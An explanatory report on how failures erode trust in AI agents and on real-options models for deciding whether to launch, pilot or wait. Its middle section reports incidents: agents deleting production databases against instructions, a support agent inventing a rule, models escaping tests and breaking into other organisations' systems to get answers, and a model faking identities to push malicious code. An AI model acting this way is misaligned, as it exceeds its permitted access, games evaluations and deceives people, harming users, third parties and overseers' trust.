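An agent can lose trust even if it makes no mistake. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with an agent that could read files and send emails. Students trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the action they most wanted to approve first (4.65). They reacted less strongly when it checked the final version of a graded assignment, which had higher stakes but a result they could verify themselves. Students regretted letting the agent act without showing them what it would do, even when they considered the result a success. The retailer's customers might react similarly if its agent closed a complaint correctly but before they agreed to the outcome.

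### When AI agents distrust each other

The timing of failures may matter as much as their number. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this on language models by having four agents play a series of games. Each agent knows one part of a four-part password, and the team escapes if any agent submits the whole password correctly. An agent can spend a coin to check a teammate's part. The game eliminates an agent that submits a wrong password, but if nobody submits a password, it eliminates an agent at random. Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that determines when it is wrong.

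Chen measures trust by how much less the agents check each other than copies of the same model do without memory of earlier games. When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less.

Some models aimed a larger share of their later checks at an agent that had failed twice in a row than at one whose two failures were spread apart. After the scripted agent failed in the first two games, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at that agent. When the failures came in the first and fifth games, the share was only 24%, about what it would have been if the model had checked every agent equally. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shares were 53% and 37%.

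But clustering hardly changed how much these models checked in total. Sonnet made 2.13 checks per game after clustered failures and 2.11 after separated ones, while Opus made 2.23 and 2.27. Their scores were also almost the same. The models' extra suspicion led them to check the culprit more and other teammates less, so the lasting damage was to one agent's reputation and had little effect on the team's results. Each pattern of failures had only ten runs.

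No people took part in the experiment, so it provides no direct evidence about them. The models carried a written summary from one game to the next, and Chen suggests that they turned two consecutive failures into a story about an unreliable teammate. People may remember failures in a similar way. But the retailer's customers can leave and can read about failures elsewhere, whereas these agents had to keep playing with the same team and got no outside news. The retailer would need its own records to find out whether twenty wrong refunds in one weekend drive away more customers than twenty over a year.

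### What became public in 2025 and 2026

The earliest well-known failures harmed the agents' own users. In April 2025 an AI support agent at Cursor, which makes software for programmers, told users that their licences worked on only one device. Customers cancelled subscriptions, and the company had to explain that the agent had invented the rule (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues, 2026, *Your trusted advocate or your rebellious Frankenstein*).

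That July the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live production database, although he had told it to change nothing. Another programmer lost his production database and the systems around it when an agent ran a destructive command. He recovered the data after 24 hours with Amazon's help, according to *your ai agent fails 97.5 percent of real work*. He then stopped letting the agent execute commands and began reviewing every infrastructure change himself.

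In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had escaped from tests or broken into other organisations' systems. TechTarget lists the events in order.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers |
| 30 July | Anthropic's Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems in three incidents, one of which went unnoticed for months |
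| 5 August | Meta's model had breached another company's systems during a test |
| 5 August | An Anthropic model in a British government test had created fake identities to persuade a developer to accept malicious code |
| Days later | A model from the Chinese company Moonshot had escaped its test environment to look up answers |

METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the Hugging Face attack. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. That month the Australian government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

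On 26 September Axios reported that AI companies had recorded at least tens of thousands of agent incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the industry, relayed the report in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* and called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. He saw a very real chance that "nobody will ever trust American AI, ever again".

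Most people who use agents at work or in a shop lost nothing in these break-ins and only read about them. But this kind of failure seems to worry users most. In Mittal and colleagues' study, people were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed security controls. Their willingness averaged 2.14 out of 5, compared with about 3 for other failures, although only 17 people rated the security failure.

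### What companies told VentureBeat

The technology publication VentureBeat surveyed companies in July and August 2026, before and after many of these disclosures. It asked whether they let agents make production changes (changes to live systems) based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives the results for organisations that deploy autonomous agents.

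| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed production changes, or are building towards them | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |

The 56% in August is made up of the 32% of companies that already allow such changes for certain low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% that are building towards allowing them within a year. So the fall doesn't necessarily mean that many companies took permissions away from working agents. Some may only have dropped a plan to grant them.

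The two surveys also had different respondents. They were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so managers alarmed by the news from Hugging Face may have been more likely to answer the August survey about agents' reliability. That could change the result even if opinion within each company stayed the same. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

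People with the final say on buying AI made up 53% of respondents in August and 44% in July. This difference does not explain the fall in the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes, because that share also fell within this group, from 88% to 61%.

Companies may have been unusually optimistic in July. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), an earlier survey of 157 companies, found that two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. Measured from that survey, the drop to 56% is about 11 points instead of 19, although the earlier figure may include companies without agents. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* also reports that the share of companies that fully trusted automated tests almost tripled between June and July, while the share whose agents had passed the tests and then failed customers did not change. If confidence can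 rise that quickly without better results, some of the later fall may also have little to do with how well agents performed.

The break-ins may have made companies more cautious, but so may companies' own bad experiences. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that, within the past year, an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. Plumb warns that the data do not establish why companies became more cautious. The call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development cannot explain the change, because he published it in September, after the survey.

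A company's own failures do not always make it more cautious either. In July, VentureBeat found that organisations whose agents had passed a test and then failed a customer were the most likely to be removing human review. Mittal and colleagues found something similar among individual users, and both findings have the same weakness. A company that uses agents for everything will have more failures and is probably also keener to automate, so the failures may not have made it bolder.

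Companies' spending plans changed less than their answers about approval. The share that expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability was 31% in July and 30% in August. Meanwhile, use of OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59%. Companies seem to have wanted more evidence about their agents while becoming less willing to let it replace a person's approval.

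### What customers say about service agents

Sonnenfeld and colleagues cite the 2025 National Customer Rage Survey, in which 88% of online shoppers who believed they had dealt directly with AI described the experience as unfavourable. The figure probably overstates dissatisfaction because people are more likely to notice AI when it goes wrong than when it solves their problem quickly.

Whether people prefer an AI agent also depends on the alternative. In surveys by the consultancy McKinsey, also cited by Sonnenfeld and colleagues, 44% of AI users said they would rather talk to an AI voice agent at once than wait less than a minute for a person, and 70% said so when the wait was ten minutes. The retailer could therefore make its agent more popular by understaffing its phone lines, without learning whether customers trust the agent.

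Sonnenfeld and colleagues also point to complaints filed with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which rose from about 770,000 to more than 1.5 million over two years spanning the launch of ChatGPT. The increase was concentrated at firms more exposed to AI. This is weak evidence against agents, since ChatGPT made it much easier to write a complaint, and those firms may differ from others in many ways.

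### Agents withdrawn and agents added

Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, and 74% said their company had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that exposure of customer data was the most common trigger. In 16% of cases, companies could not work out what had gone wrong.

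A company counts towards the 74% if it has withdrawn a single agent, so the figure does not imply mass abandonment. Jitterbit (2026), another software company, found that its survey respondents had an average of 28 agents each, though not all of these deal with customers. If every agent had a 5% chance of being withdrawn (a number invented for illustration), a company with 28 would have a 76% chance of withdrawing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁸). A company with 40 agents, the number Jitterbit's respondents expected by the end of the year, would have an 87% chance. The share of companies that have ever withdrawn an agent could therefore keep rising even if agents became no less reliable and adoption continued to grow.

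Sinch found that rollbacks were more common, at 81%, among companies with the most mature rules for managing AI. Those companies may run more agents or be better at noticing faults. A company that has never switched off an agent may not be checking for faults.

Other surveys show adoption growing. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) found that half of agent projects were in production for limited uses and 23% were in mature, company-wide use. Customer-facing uses were growing fastest. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (12 August 2026) found that 74% of business leaders expected nearly half of their processes to be redesigned or rebuilt around agents within four years. But 75% thought people working with agents create more value than automation by agents alone.

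The research firm Gartner forecasts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their current agent projects by the end of 2027. They may do so because the projects cost too much or do too little, not only because they have lost trust in agents.

Dynatrace, Jitterbit and Sinch all sell software to companies that use agents, and most of these figures record what managers say. Measured use is better evidence. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that people handed a whole task to its coding agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025. At the freight company C.H. Robinson, agents now answer every request from carriers, whereas 60% were answered before automation. Neither figure shows what users did after the summer of 2026. Developers could help show this by publishing weekly counts of how many tasks their business customers gave to agents and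 how many of those a person had to approve.

### More use, less freedom

There is little sign so far that companies are abandoning agents. Only 16% of respondents to VentureBeat's August survey worked for organisations that did not deploy autonomous agents, and even the programmer whose agent destroyed his database responded by restricting the agent. The evidence suggests that companies are adding agents while supervising them more closely. In customer service, use appears to be growing despite distrust. Many people say they dislike the agents but use them because the company offers them first or the wait for a person is too long.

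Trust covers both adopting an agent and letting it act unchecked, so one can fall while the other rises. The loss then shows up as the extra work of approving agents' actions rather than as a drop in users. The fall from 75% to 56% means that about a quarter fewer organisations were allowing or planning unreviewed changes. For a rough estimate of the loss, suppose those changes account for 30% of agents' value to these organisations, an invented figure. If public failures caused the whole fall and it never reversed, the organisations would lose about 8% of their agents' value, so φ, the persistence of trust loss, would be about 0.08.

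If companies regain confidence within a year, φ will be closer to zero. A worse incident, or a law that requires approval for every action, could make it much larger. φ could also be larger for the retailer's refund agent, because shoppers who distrust it can ask for a person instead of supervising it more closely.

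## Calculating whether to launch, run a pilot or wait

The retailer's managers now have some idea of how large φ might be, but they still have to weigh it against what they would give up by going slowly. Economists call the opportunity to invest now or later a real option. Option value is the gain from waiting to decide until more is known. Economists developed the theory for factories and oil fields and left out customers' trust, so the retailer has to add it.

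### The value of being able to wait

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now gains $300. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises gains $386 on average. The firm should therefore wait, even though building at once is profitable. It should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, so the factory must be worth at least 1.7 times its cost.

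Waiting is valuable here because the firm cannot get its $800 back and can still build next year. If it had to build now or never, or could always sell the factory for what it paid, it should build whenever the expected value exceeded the cost.

Most projects change in value continuously rather than once. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out the best rule for a project whose value V moves up and down at random, and which the firm can start at any time by paying a cost I that it cannot recover. Dixit and Pindyck made the rule standard in their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*. The firm should invest once V reaches

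V* = β/(β − 1) × I,

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the interest rate. The payout rate, δ, is the project's yearly earnings as a share of its value. The firm misses out on these earnings while it waits. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V.

The multiple β/(β − 1) follows from two conditions. Until the firm invests, its option is worth aV^β, where a is a constant. At the threshold, the option must be worth what the firm gains by investing, so aV^β = V − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate with V there, so βaV^(β−1) = 1. Otherwise a different threshold would be better. Multiplying the second equation by V/β gives aV^β = V/β. Therefore V/β = V − I, which gives V = Iβ/(β − 1).

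With an interest rate of 4%, the rule gives these multiples.

| Volatility | Value needed, as a multiple of cost, at a payout rate of 4% | At a payout rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Suppose the retailer would have to spend $4 million to connect its refund agent to the payment system and retrain employees. At a payout rate of 4%, it should wait until the agent is worth $8 million if volatility is 20%, or about $15 million if volatility is 40%.

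The often-quoted multiple of 2 probably overstates the case for waiting with AI agents. A refund agent starts saving wages at once, and a better one may replace it within a few years, so it earns a large share of its total value each year. The second column probably fits the retailer better than the first.

The retailer also has less reason to wait if the opportunity might disappear. In the working paper behind their article, McDonald and Siegel (1982) allow for the project's value suddenly dropping to zero, as it might if another company released a better product. A project that may collapse has to earn more now to be worth the same today, so the firm gives up more by waiting. With interest at 4%, volatility of 20% and no expected growth, a 5% chance of collapse each year lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.6.

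### Why only bad news matters

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Ben Bernanke (1983) describes how a firm weighs the extra returns from committing early against the information it would gain by waiting. His "bad news principle" is that, for a given current return, the firm's willingness to invest now depends only on how bad the possible bad news is, not on the possible good news.

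In Pindyck's factory example, suppose the price of widgets might rise to $250 instead of $150. Building now would gain $800 and waiting would gain $886. Both figures are $500 higher than before, so waiting is still better by $86. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) explains that the firm collects the revenue that follows good news whether it invested early or waited, so that revenue cancels out of the comparison. If the good price is still $150 but the bad price is $70 instead of $50, building now gains $400 and waiting still gains $386, so the firm should build now.

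In his earlier working paper, Bernanke (1980) gives a rule that managers can apply without calculus. A firm should invest if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that investing will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. By waiting, the widget firm loses $100 of revenue but saves about $73 by spending its $800 a year later, for a net cost of $27. It also avoids a 50% chance of owning a factory worth $250 less than it cost. Avoiding that risk is worth about $114 today. The difference, apart from rounding, is the $86 that Pindyck found.

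An optimistic forecast of what agents will eventually do is a reason for the retailer to launch this year instead of next only if waiting would lose it some of those later gains. Its managers would do better to estimate how badly a launch could go and how much the retailer would lose by waiting a year.

A firm that can back out of an investment loses less if it goes badly. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found that being able to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while being able to disinvest raises it. The retailer can expand later by raising the refund limit, and can disinvest by switching the agent off. If only money were at stake, being able to switch the agent off would be a good reason to start soon, but doing so cannot restore lost trust.

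### Tewari's model of deploying, piloting and waiting

In the classic models, a company either invests or waits. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, adds the option of running a pilot and applies the theory to companies adopting AI. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and enterprise software, and discloses that Omega may hold investments affected by the paper's subject. Readers can check the algebra, but the conclusions also depend on what Tewari chose to include in the model.

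The model has two dates, treated here as this year and next. A company's yearly surplus from AI is its skill at using AI, k, multiplied by the AI's capability, m. (Tewari also multiplies by the importance of the task, which is set to 1 here.) The AI's capability is m₀ this year and M next year, where M is uncertain and has an average of μ. Full deployment costs I, which the company cannot recover, and γ is the discount factor for next year's money. The company has three choices.

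- Deploy now: k₀m₀ − I + γ(k₀ + d)(m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)). The company earns a surplus at once and gains skill d from running the system. But it captures only a fraction ρ of the improvement in AI, because it built its system around this year's models.
- Run a pilot: −p + γE[max((k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)]. It pays p, earns nothing this year and gains skill ℓ. Next year it deploys only if that is profitable.
- Wait: γE[max(k₀M − I, 0)]. It pays nothing and learns nothing, but also deploys next year only if that is profitable.

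E is the average over the possible values of M. Tewari's illustrative figures are k₀ = 0.8, m₀ = 1, I = 2, γ = 0.95, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and p = 0.12.

Uncertainty about future AI favours pilots and waiting because the company can deploy if AI improves a great deal and stay out if it doesn't. Suppose next year's AI will certainly have a capability of 1.8. A company that has only waited would earn 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 by deploying it, which is less than the cost of 2, so waiting is worth nothing. After a pilot, the company's skill is 1.2, so it would earn 2.16, and the pilot is worth 0.95 × (2.16 − 2) − 0.12, or about 0.03. Now suppose capability is equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.6. The average is still 1.8, but the pilot is now worth about 0.41 and waiting about 0.04. Deploying now is worth the same in both cases because the company has already paid the cost and its average earnings don't change.

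In the model, faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment. The table applies Tewari's formulas and assumed spread of outcomes to a company that would capture half of future improvement (ρ = 0.5).

| | Expected capability next year of 1.8 | Expected capability next year of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Pilot | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Wait | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Better AI next year raises the value of all three choices, but it raises the pilot's value most, enough that the company should switch from deploying to piloting. Before discounting, a small rise in next year's capability adds ρ(k₀ + d) per unit to the value of deploying now. It adds k₀ + ℓ per unit to the value of a pilot, multiplied by the probability that the company will want to deploy next year. In the first column that probability is about 57%, so the pilot gains 1.2 × 0.57 ≈ 0.69 for each unit of progress,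 while deploying now gains 0.5. If the company could swap in new models easily enough to capture 80% of the improvement, deploying now would be best in both columns.

The pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. In the first column, the pilot is worth running at a cost of up to about 0.22. Tewari points out that a polished demonstration may teach a company almost nothing it can use later. For the retailer, a record of which refund requests need human judgment will still be useful when the underlying model changes, but instructions tuned to one model's quirks may not be.

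This model leaves out damage to trust. A deployed system may earn less than the company hoped, but it never fails in public or drives users away. Tewari also assumes the company knows in advance how much skill it will gain from a pilot, but acknowledges that a real pilot might reveal that the project is not viable. The retailer wants a pilot mainly to find flaws before most of its customers do, so it needs a calculation that includes those flaws.

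### Adding lost trust

Suppose that a full launch of the refund agent would earn the retailer $10 million in the first year and $100 million in later years. There is a 20% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw, in which case a full launch leads to a public failure. The retailer then repairs the agent, but loses a share φ of the later $100 million because some customers stay away. The example ignores discounting and the cost of the repair, and all of its figures are invented. In millions of dollars, launching is worth

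110 − 0.2 × 100φ = 110 − 20φ.

Alternatively, the retailer could run a pilot for a year, earning $1 million, and then launch fully. If there is a flaw, the pilot finds it 95% of the time, though one find in ten becomes a public failure anyway, perhaps because a customer in the pilot calls a newspaper. A flaw that the pilot misses causes a public failure after the launch. The chance of a public failure is therefore 0.2 × (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.029, and piloting is worth

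1 + 100 − 0.029 × 100φ = 101 − 2.9φ.

The pilot earns $9 million less in the first year but reduces the expected loss of trust by $17.1φ million, so it is the better choice when φ exceeds 9/17.1, or about 0.53.

| φ | Launch ($ million) | Pilot ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 106.0 | 100.4 | Launch |
| 0.4 | 102.0 | 99.8 | Launch |
| 0.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 | Pilot |
| 1 | 90.0 | 98.1 | Pilot |

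If the flaw appears only in use, waiting a year without a pilot is worth 100 − 20φ, which is $10 million less than launching at once, whatever φ is. Waiting can be the best choice only if somebody would find the flaw in the meantime.

These figures support moving quickly. The collapse of HPV vaccination in Japan, one of the worst losses of trust on record, suggested a φ of roughly 0.4, and the recent retreat from unreviewed agents suggested about 0.08. In this example the retailer should launch at either value, and it would gain about $2 million at 0.4 or $8 million at 0.08.

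The retailer can use its average estimate of φ without knowing the exact value, because both payoffs are straight lines in φ. For example, if it thinks a public failure would have a φ of 0.1 with 70% probability and 1 with 30% probability, the average is 0.37 and launching is better. But relying on the average only makes sense for a company that could survive the worst case. A start-up whose only product is the agent should be more cautious than the average suggests, because it would have no other business left if φ were 1.

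### What changes the answer

The answer is very sensitive to the chance of a hidden flaw.

| Chance of a hidden flaw | φ above which the pilot is better |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | None |
| 20% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.21 |

The pilot is better whenever the chance of a flaw multiplied by φ exceeds about 0.105. If the chance of a flaw is 10% or less, the retailer should launch at once, even if a public failure would drive customers away forever. The managers put the chance at 30% before their first pilot of 200 refunds, and at that level a φ of 0.4 is enough to justify a pilot.

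The quality of the pilot matters just as much. If it found only half of the flaws instead of 95%, the break-even φ would be 1, so the pilot could at best match an immediate launch. A pilot that handles a few easy refunds for friendly customers may well find only half. Finding 95% takes enough cases of the right kind.

Later earnings also affect the retailer's choice, because a public failure would take away part of its good outcome. This seems to contradict the bad news principle, but the widget firm collects the revenue from good news whether it builds now or later. If the retailer's later earnings were $200 million instead of $100 million, φ would have to exceed only 0.26, rather than 0.53, for the pilot to be better. Someone who expects agents to become enormously valuable therefore has more reason to protect customers' trust in them now, unless the first year is also worth more. If first-year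 earnings doubled too, for both the launch and the pilot, the break-even would return to 0.53.

Two of the simplifications favour the pilot. First, the example ignores discounting. If the later earnings arrived five years from now and the retailer discounted them at 10% a year, they would be worth only $62 million today, and φ would have to exceed 0.85. Second, the example assumes that the retailer loses only first-year earnings while it runs the pilot. If rivals used that year to take 5% of its later earnings, the break-even φ would be about 0.81.

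However, the example counts only the retailer's own money. It leaves out losses to customers whose refunds go to the wrong people, and to other companies whose agents lose users because of the retailer's failure. A regulator would have to include both, so it could reasonably want a pilot even when the retailer's calculation favours a launch.

### Calling any delay an option

A delay has option value only if the company might learn something that would change its decision, so a manager's claim to be keeping options open doesn't by itself justify waiting. If the widget firm waited a year and then built the factory whatever the price, it would gain $273 on average, $27 less than if it had built at once.

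Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that investing in stages creates an option only if the company can abandon the project after a bad result. A company that raises its agent's refund limit every quarter regardless of how the agent performs has no such option, because it has already committed to every increase.

Adner and Levinthal also explain why the theory fits shares better than new products. The holder of a share option cannot affect the share's value and can look up its price at any time, whereas the retailer keeps changing its agent and has no market price for it. They conclude that the theory suits well-defined investments, such as a factory abroad, better than open-ended development of a technology. Letting an existing agent pay refunds without approval is fairly well defined, but the retailer should be wary of putting an option value on open-ended exploration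 of what agents could do for the business.

Adoption figures alone can't show which companies have a good reason to wait. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from large organisations reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Some of the smaller companies may be sensibly waiting for better or cheaper agents, while others may have put off the decision. A company with a good reason to wait should be able to say what information it is waiting for, when it expects to have it and how it would act on each possible result.

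### Pilots that nobody will end

A pilot limits the company's losses only if somebody is willing to stop it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pilot costs $1 million a year and has a 30% chance of leading to something worth $5 million. If the company stops a failed pilot after one year, the pilot is worth $0.5 million on average. If the company lets a failed pilot run for two more years, it spends another $1.4 million on average, and the pilot is worth minus $0.9 million.

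Adner and Levinthal think companies often keep projects going when they should end them, because nobody can prove that a project has failed. If the retailer's agent mishandles refunds over $100, its supporters can say that the next model will do better, or that the agent should try exchanges instead. They might be right, and no result from the pilot can rule that out. Managers at one high-technology firm used the term "death row" for projects that the company had formally marked for termination but kept extending.

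To an executive with twenty pilots, each one is a small bet, but the manager running one may think she will lose her chance at a promotion if it ends. Her commitment makes the pilot more likely to succeed but also makes her a poor judge of when to stop it.

Formal checkpoints don't always help. *Stage-Gate Escalation* reviews how the former phone maker Sony Ericsson funded innovation projects, which had to pass through a series of stages meant to keep early commitments small. Early on, too much was uncertain for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Later, when better information was available, people were focused on finishing the project and were discouraged from updating the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the extra attention this drew to the project seemed to make cancellation less likely. We can't tell from one company how common this is, but the retailer could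 easily repeat it, since a refund agent is hardest to judge in its first weeks and becomes difficult to cancel once staff have rearranged their work around it.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is for the company to fix, before the pilot starts, its scope, its deadline and the results that would end it. Tewari likewise asks for one observable condition that turns a pilot into a deployment and another that ends it. However, a strict deadline may end a pilot that has failed at its original purpose but produced something useful. The retailer can reduce this risk by requiring anyone with a new idea to propose it as a separate pilot, with its own budget, instead of using it to extend the old one.

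Deloitte found that only 25% of respondents had moved 40% or more of their AI pilots into production. The other pilots may have served their purpose if companies ended them because they failed their tests. But some may still be running, in which case the companies are paying for options they will probably never use. It would be more useful to survey how many pilots companies had ended, and how long after the first bad result. Adner and Levinthal expect companies that really manage projects as options to abandon more of them, and sooner.

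### Choosing φ to suit the decision

Managers who have already made up their minds can justify their choice by picking a φ above or below the break-even value of 0.53. Someone who wants to launch can set φ at 0.3 and cite the polio vaccine, which recovered within about two years, while someone who wants a pilot can set it at 0.8 and cite new nuclear plants, which have still not recovered after four decades. Neither value is obviously unreasonable. Managers can also adjust the chance of a flaw, which affects the answer just as much and is easier to change unnoticed.

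The simplest protection is for each manager to write down their estimates of φ and of the chance of a flaw, with reasons, before anyone works out the break-even. They should also say which past cases they are relying on and why the retailer's customers would behave similarly. If the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even, the calculation cannot settle the question yet. It may then be better to spend a month finding out how former users of the agent behave than to argue about the average.

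Managers' other decisions can show whether they believe their own estimate of φ. With a 20% chance of a flaw and a φ of 0.8, launching immediately has an expected cost of $16 million in lost trust. Managers who believe that estimate should be glad to pay $2 million for an outside test that would find half of such flaws before anyone else did. If they refuse but still cite the risk to trust as their reason for delay, they probably have some other reason. Managers who put φ at 0.1 should be able to explain how they would keep or win back the other 90% of the agent's later value.

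## Comparing what is learned from use with what is learned by waiting

The retailer's calculation gave no reason to wait because it assumed that the hidden flaw could be found only by using the agent. If a year of laboratory tests could find the flaw, waiting might be better than launching or running a pilot. Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree about whether its dangers become clearer with time or only with use. Those who expect time to reveal the dangers advise going slowly, while those who think only use will reveal them advise going quickly.

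Learning by waiting means gaining information that comes with time or laboratory work, regardless of how many people use the technology. Learning by use means gaining information that appears only when people deploy the technology. Economists disagree about how fast to deploy mostly because they assume different kinds of learning.

### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster but may lead to a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors already using the new technology then cannot switch back to the old one.

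In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, people initially put the probability of a disaster at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. If 20 years pass without one, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 8%, and after 40 years it is about 3%. They assume that people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, and defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

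Under that assumption, using the technology teaches nothing extra, and each sector that adopts it adds to the damage that society may be unable to undo. The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm. In the example, a disaster does damage worth one to five times what the technology produces in that sector, and half of the sectors using it cannot switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the new one should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60.

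A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Second, faster growth puts more of the technology's total value far in the future, so a delay gives up a smaller share of that value. At a discount rate of 4%, a sector that waits a year gives up about 1.4% of the total value of a technology growing at 2.6%, but only about 0.2% if the growth rate is 3.8%.

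Faster progress can still bring the first adoption forward, because the faster technology soon outperforms the old one. By their formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18. By year 30, however, the slower technology would be in 29% of sectors and the faster one in 14%.

The retailer's example led to a similar conclusion. When only the retailer's later earnings rose, the pilot became the better choice at a lower φ, the persistence of trust loss. But Acemoglu and Lensman also show that their result reverses when damages are small. In sectors where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though still in steps. A wrong refund does much less damage than an AI-aided cyberattack on a power grid, so their argument for slowing down as AI improves best fits the more dangerous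 uses.

In this model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could correct this if regulators set it separately for each sector. A single tax rate delays every sector but cannot change which one adopts first, which matters if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a sandbox, in which sectors with low potential damage can adopt when they choose and the others wait until a set date. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn about the risks, but leave that possibility to later work.

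### When only use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines that possibility in a two-period model. The technology is harmful with probability μ. Adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and also does damage d if the technology is harmful. In the calculations here, b is 1, d is 4, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so a gain in the second period is worth 90% of the same gain now. Without learning, adoption would gain 1 − 4μ per period on average, so it would be worthwhile only if μ were below 0.25.

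Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of people who adopt in the first period. If half of them adopt a harmful technology, there is a 50% chance that everyone knows it is harmful before the second period.

Suppose first that people can stop using the technology. If everyone adopts, any harm is certain to show, and they continue only if there is none. The total expected value is

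(1 − 4μ) + 0.9(1 − μ) = 1.9 − 4.9μ,

which is positive as long as μ is below about 0.39. In general the threshold is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). At a harm probability of 0.3, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period and gains 0.63 in the second, so it is worth losing money at first to find out.

A small trial can be worse than none. If the probability of harm starts at 0.3, a trial covering less than 22% of users leaves it above 0.25 even if no harm appears, so people would still refuse the technology. The trial would have left them worse off without changing their decision. The retailer's pilot of a few easy refunds has the same weakness.

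Now suppose that people cannot stop using it. Let the harm probability be 0.2 and let a share x adopt in the first period. If no harm appears, everyone else adopts in the second. The total expected value is

0.2x + 0.18 + 0.54x(1 − x).

The early adopters gain 0.2x in the first period, and 0.18 is what everyone would gain in the second if they learned nothing. The last term is the value of learning. With probability 0.2x the technology is harmful and people discover it, which saves each of the remaining 1 − x users a loss of 3, and 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 is 0.54. This term is largest when half of the users adopt, since a larger group reveals more but leaves fewer people to benefit. The early gains then push the best share above half, to

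x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)) = 1/2 + 0.2/1.08 ≈ 0.69.

Gans's January 2024 draft states these payoffs correctly but derives some results from them incorrectly. It prints the threshold for reversible adoption with a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold from 0.39 to 0.61. The higher threshold would permit full adoption at a harm probability of 0.5, where it would lose 0.55 on average. The draft's formula for irreversible adoption is also wrong and would give 94% instead of 69%. These errors do not affect the general conclusion that learning by use favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. Gans (2025) draws the same conclusion in the abstract of the published article.

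Gans also works out what happens if laboratories find the harm instead, with a probability λ that doesn't depend on how many people adopt. The table uses the same benefit and damage and sets λ at 50%.

| | Best first-period adoption if people learn by use | Best first-period adoption if people learn by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, 20% chance of harm | Everyone | Everyone |
| Reversible, 30% chance of harm | Everyone | Nobody yet |
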